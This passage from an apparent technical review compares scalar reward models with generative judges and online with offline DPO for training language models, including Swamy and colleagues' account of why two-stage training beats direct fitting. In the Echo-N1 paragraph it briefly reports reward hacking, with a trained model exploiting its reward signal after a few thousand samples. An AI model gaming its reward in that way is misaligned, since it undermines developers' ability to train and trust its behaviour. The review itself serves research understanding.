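*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) comes closest to a fair test. It compares two scalar reward models with an ordinary Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a judge, using each to train Qwen3-8B on open-ended user prompts. The reward models and the judge all had eight billion parameters.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
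|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1% | 65.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Athene (scalar) | 70.9% | 71.2% | 25.4% | 57.9% |
| Skywork (scalar) | 68.6% | 72.3% | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted judge) | 71.4% | 77.1% | 32.7% | 61.9% |

The judge's lead on hard prompts is well outside the margin of error of about 1.6 points. It leads Athene by 4 points on creative writing, more than the margin on either score, but the two are almost level on length-controlled AlpacaEval. A judge that writes text also uses more compute per response than a reward model of the same size. One of the paper's prompts has the judge assess a single response, so the result favours generative judges in general rather than comparison specifically.

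A small industrial test supports the same conclusion. *SHE* (2025), a paper on relevance in e-commerce search, added each kind of reward model to a GRPO baseline with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 77.04. The scalar model raised the score by 0.27 and the generative model by 0.62.

Scalar reward models may still be the better choice when the model has to be small. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often reward models agreed with labelled preferences. Scalar models did better than generative ones at seven or eight billion parameters, but they improved little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between seven and 32 billion. This would help explain why the developers moving to generative judges are those with very large models.

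A model that agrees more often with labels doesn't necessarily train a better policy. In the experiments with four-billion-parameter judges, the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not always the best source of rewards. One policy trained with a purpose-built reasoning judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version was at 542.

Part of the benefit of comparison can come from rescaling a score. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation with WorldPM, a scalar reward model, using either its raw score or the probability it implied that the response was better than a reference answer. Reward hacking still appeared with the probability, but after about 4,000 samples instead of about 3,000. Both versions rank the responses to a prompt identically, but the logistic function that gives the probability flattens out,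 so raising a response from 2 points above the reference to 6 points above it adds 4 to the raw score and only 0.12 to the probability.

ArenaRL argues for comparisons because scores for open-ended tasks suffer from "discriminative collapse", in which a judge gives similar responses nearly identical scores and noise decides their order. GRPO can make this worse, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores magnifies small gaps. ArenaRL compares responses in a tournament instead, and reports substantial gains on travel planning, research reports and writing.

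None of these experiments gives both signals the same compute. A matched comparison would let the scalar run use the compute it saves on judging, for example to sample more responses per prompt. The available results suggest that a good generative judge is at least as useful as a scalar model of the same size, but they don't show whether it is worth the extra compute.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than generating

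Another possible reason to use a reward model is that training one first produces a better policy than fitting the policy directly to the preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with SPO, examines why this two-stage training usually beats direct methods such as offline DPO. The result is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements.

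They first show that, in an idealised setting, the two routes lead to the same place. A global reward model reads a complete response and gives it a score. A local reward model is a policy in disguise, with the response's log-probability as its score:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If we ignore the reference policy, offline DPO fits a local reward model to the comparisons. Suppose the global and local models can express exactly the same rewards, and each optimisation reaches its optimum. Then fitting a global model and maximising its score plus a bonus for randomness gives the same policy as fitting the local model directly. A similar theorem covers standard RLHF and DPO with a KL penalty.

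#### The experiments

Swamy and colleagues then compared offline and online DPO on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models. Both versions used the same loss, starting checkpoint, settings and number of updates, so only the training data differed. The offline version used the human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a global reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and formed a new pair from the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest.

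With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data, and the theorem predicts neither result.

They considered five explanations and found none of them sufficient:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** The labels on these samples came from a model trained on the old data, so they added no information about human preferences.
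- **Offline training can't keep the policy near the reference.** Both versions used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained.
- **Redundant samples make optimisation easier,** much as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier. Nearly tripling the online data with additional prompts barely improved the win rate.
- **Reward models can learn from more varied data.** The researchers replaced the human data with a narrow set of the supervised model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the policy from offline DPO.
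- **Reward models generalise better to new responses.** Global models did pick better summaries from new samples than local ones. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, and that difference itself needed explaining.

In the experiment with narrow data, online DPO only roughly matched offline DPO when it started from the supervised model. The researchers call this unsurprising because both methods were then learning from the same model's summaries, with different labels. But the result suggests that the source of the responses accounts for part of the original gap.

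#### The proposed explanation

One hypothesis is that a good judge is often simpler than a good generator, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. For example, a judge of a route through a maze only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must know which way to turn at every point.

Text generation has a similar mathematical asymmetry between judging a response and producing one. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the best policy chooses each next token in proportion to the sum of $e^{r}$ over every response that could follow from it. Suppose one first word can lead to two responses, with rewards of 2 and 0, and another can lead to two responses, each with a reward of 1. The sums are 7.39 + 1 = 8.39 and 2.72 + 2.72 = 5.44, so the best policy picks the former 61% of the time. A reward model only has to score the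 four finished responses, but the policy has to account for every possible continuation at each token, and a response of normal length has far too many to list.

Offline DPO has to learn the policy, which is a harder function than the reward model, directly from the comparisons. The two-stage method uses the comparisons to learn a simple reward model, then finds the policy through reinforcement learning, which needs computation but no more human data. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Direct fitting would provably give the same result if it could search only those policies, but nobody knows a practical way to impose that limit without training the reward model first.

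If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this by shortening the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. A round of online DPO then improved the win rate by about one point at most. In a second test, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that rewards using the same words in the same order as a human-written reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it. Online training brought no improvement in this test, although an extra pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

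#### How far the argument reaches

Both tests came out as predicted, but other explanations could also account for the results. Two-word summaries give a reward model less to choose from. A reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L ranks summaries unreliably, so it wouldn't help the policy, whatever the reason for its poor predictions. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best samples almost as well as models the same size as the policy. This is some indirect evidence that judging summaries is simple, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to generate.

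The experiments cover one kind of task, a family of small models and one round of online DPO. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should close with enough data and widen on longer tasks with many steps. The gap did not close within the available dataset, and the prediction about longer tasks remains untested. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

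Even if the hypothesis is right, it counts against offline DPO but does not favour scalar scores over comparisons. It explains why developers might train a judge and then sample new responses, but that judge can also be a pairwise preference model. Nash-MD has the same two stages, as does SPO with a trained preference model. Swamy and colleagues make this point themselves and suggest that preference models that don't assume transitivity may be better judges.

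### Other comparisons of online and offline training

Most earlier studies found that online training does better than offline training. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) summarises several in which PPO outperformed DPO overall, with occasional exceptions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) in which DPO performed worse when the preference data differed from the model's own outputs. Repeating DPO on fresh data helped, but DPO did not improve performance on hard tasks such as writing code.

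Comparisons of PPO with DPO change both the algorithm and the data, so they can't show which one matters. The survey also describes an argument by Tang and colleagues (2024) that the division between online and offline algorithms is often inaccurate, because an offline algorithm that keeps updating its data works as an online one. The iterative versions of DPO, IPO and SPPO described earlier update their data this way.

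Fresh samples from the current policy can help even without a simpler judge. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small mathematical case in which standard RLHF and offline DPO produce equally good policies and online DPO produces a better one. The model in this case can't represent the ideal policy, so some error is unavoidable, and the fresh samples change which errors training penalizes most. This shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish that it is common in language models.

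Online training is also not always worth the extra compute. In Umer and colleagues' tests, described earlier, GRPO scored less than two points higher than DPO on the same starting model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning may often give better results, but argues that offline methods are still worth developing, especially those that go beyond the original DPO. For a developer who already has good responses from a stronger model, as in Olmo 3, offline DPO remains a way to use them with little compute.

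### Explanations that nobody has tested directly

SPO did worse than a fitted reward model when labels were noisy, probably because a fitted reward model averages out errors in individual labels. A trained preference model could also average out these errors, so this result is not a clear reason to prefer scalar scores.

Scalar models may still learn more from scarce data. Scores for eight responses contain seven independent differences, while a model that can represent any set of pairwise preferences must learn 28 separate probabilities. Each comparison in a scalar model also provides information about other pairs if preferences follow a single order, but if they don't, the model is wrong in a way that more data can't correct. It is an open question which effect is larger for real annotators.

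The benefit of handling cycles may also be small on most prompts. Reward training and the minimax winner can favour different responses when preferences are cyclic, or when the majority's favourite does not have the highest Borda score. Developers who work mainly on mathematics, code and tool use have little reason to expect either case, because correct answers beat incorrect ones. This conjecture is reasonable and fits the small differences between GPM and scalar models on standard benchmarks, but it depends on how common cycles are in real preference data, which researchers have not established.

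Even if dropping the scalar reward model helped, the benchmarks would show little of the benefit. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes RewardBench as 2,985 test items covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 both label a winner for each item, so neither rewards a model for representing cyclic preferences. The same paper counts a JudgeBench verdict as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A scalar model is automatically consistent across orders, whereas a pairwise judge that guesses independently each time would be right in both only 25% of the time.

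Habit and convenience probably contributed as well. Scalar reward models such as Athene and Skywork are ready to download, and much of the standard training code takes a number for each response. This explanation is weaker than it was in 2023, because an ordinary language model can now judge responses without special training, and NVIDIA and DeepSeek both changed their source of rewards while continuing to train with GRPO.
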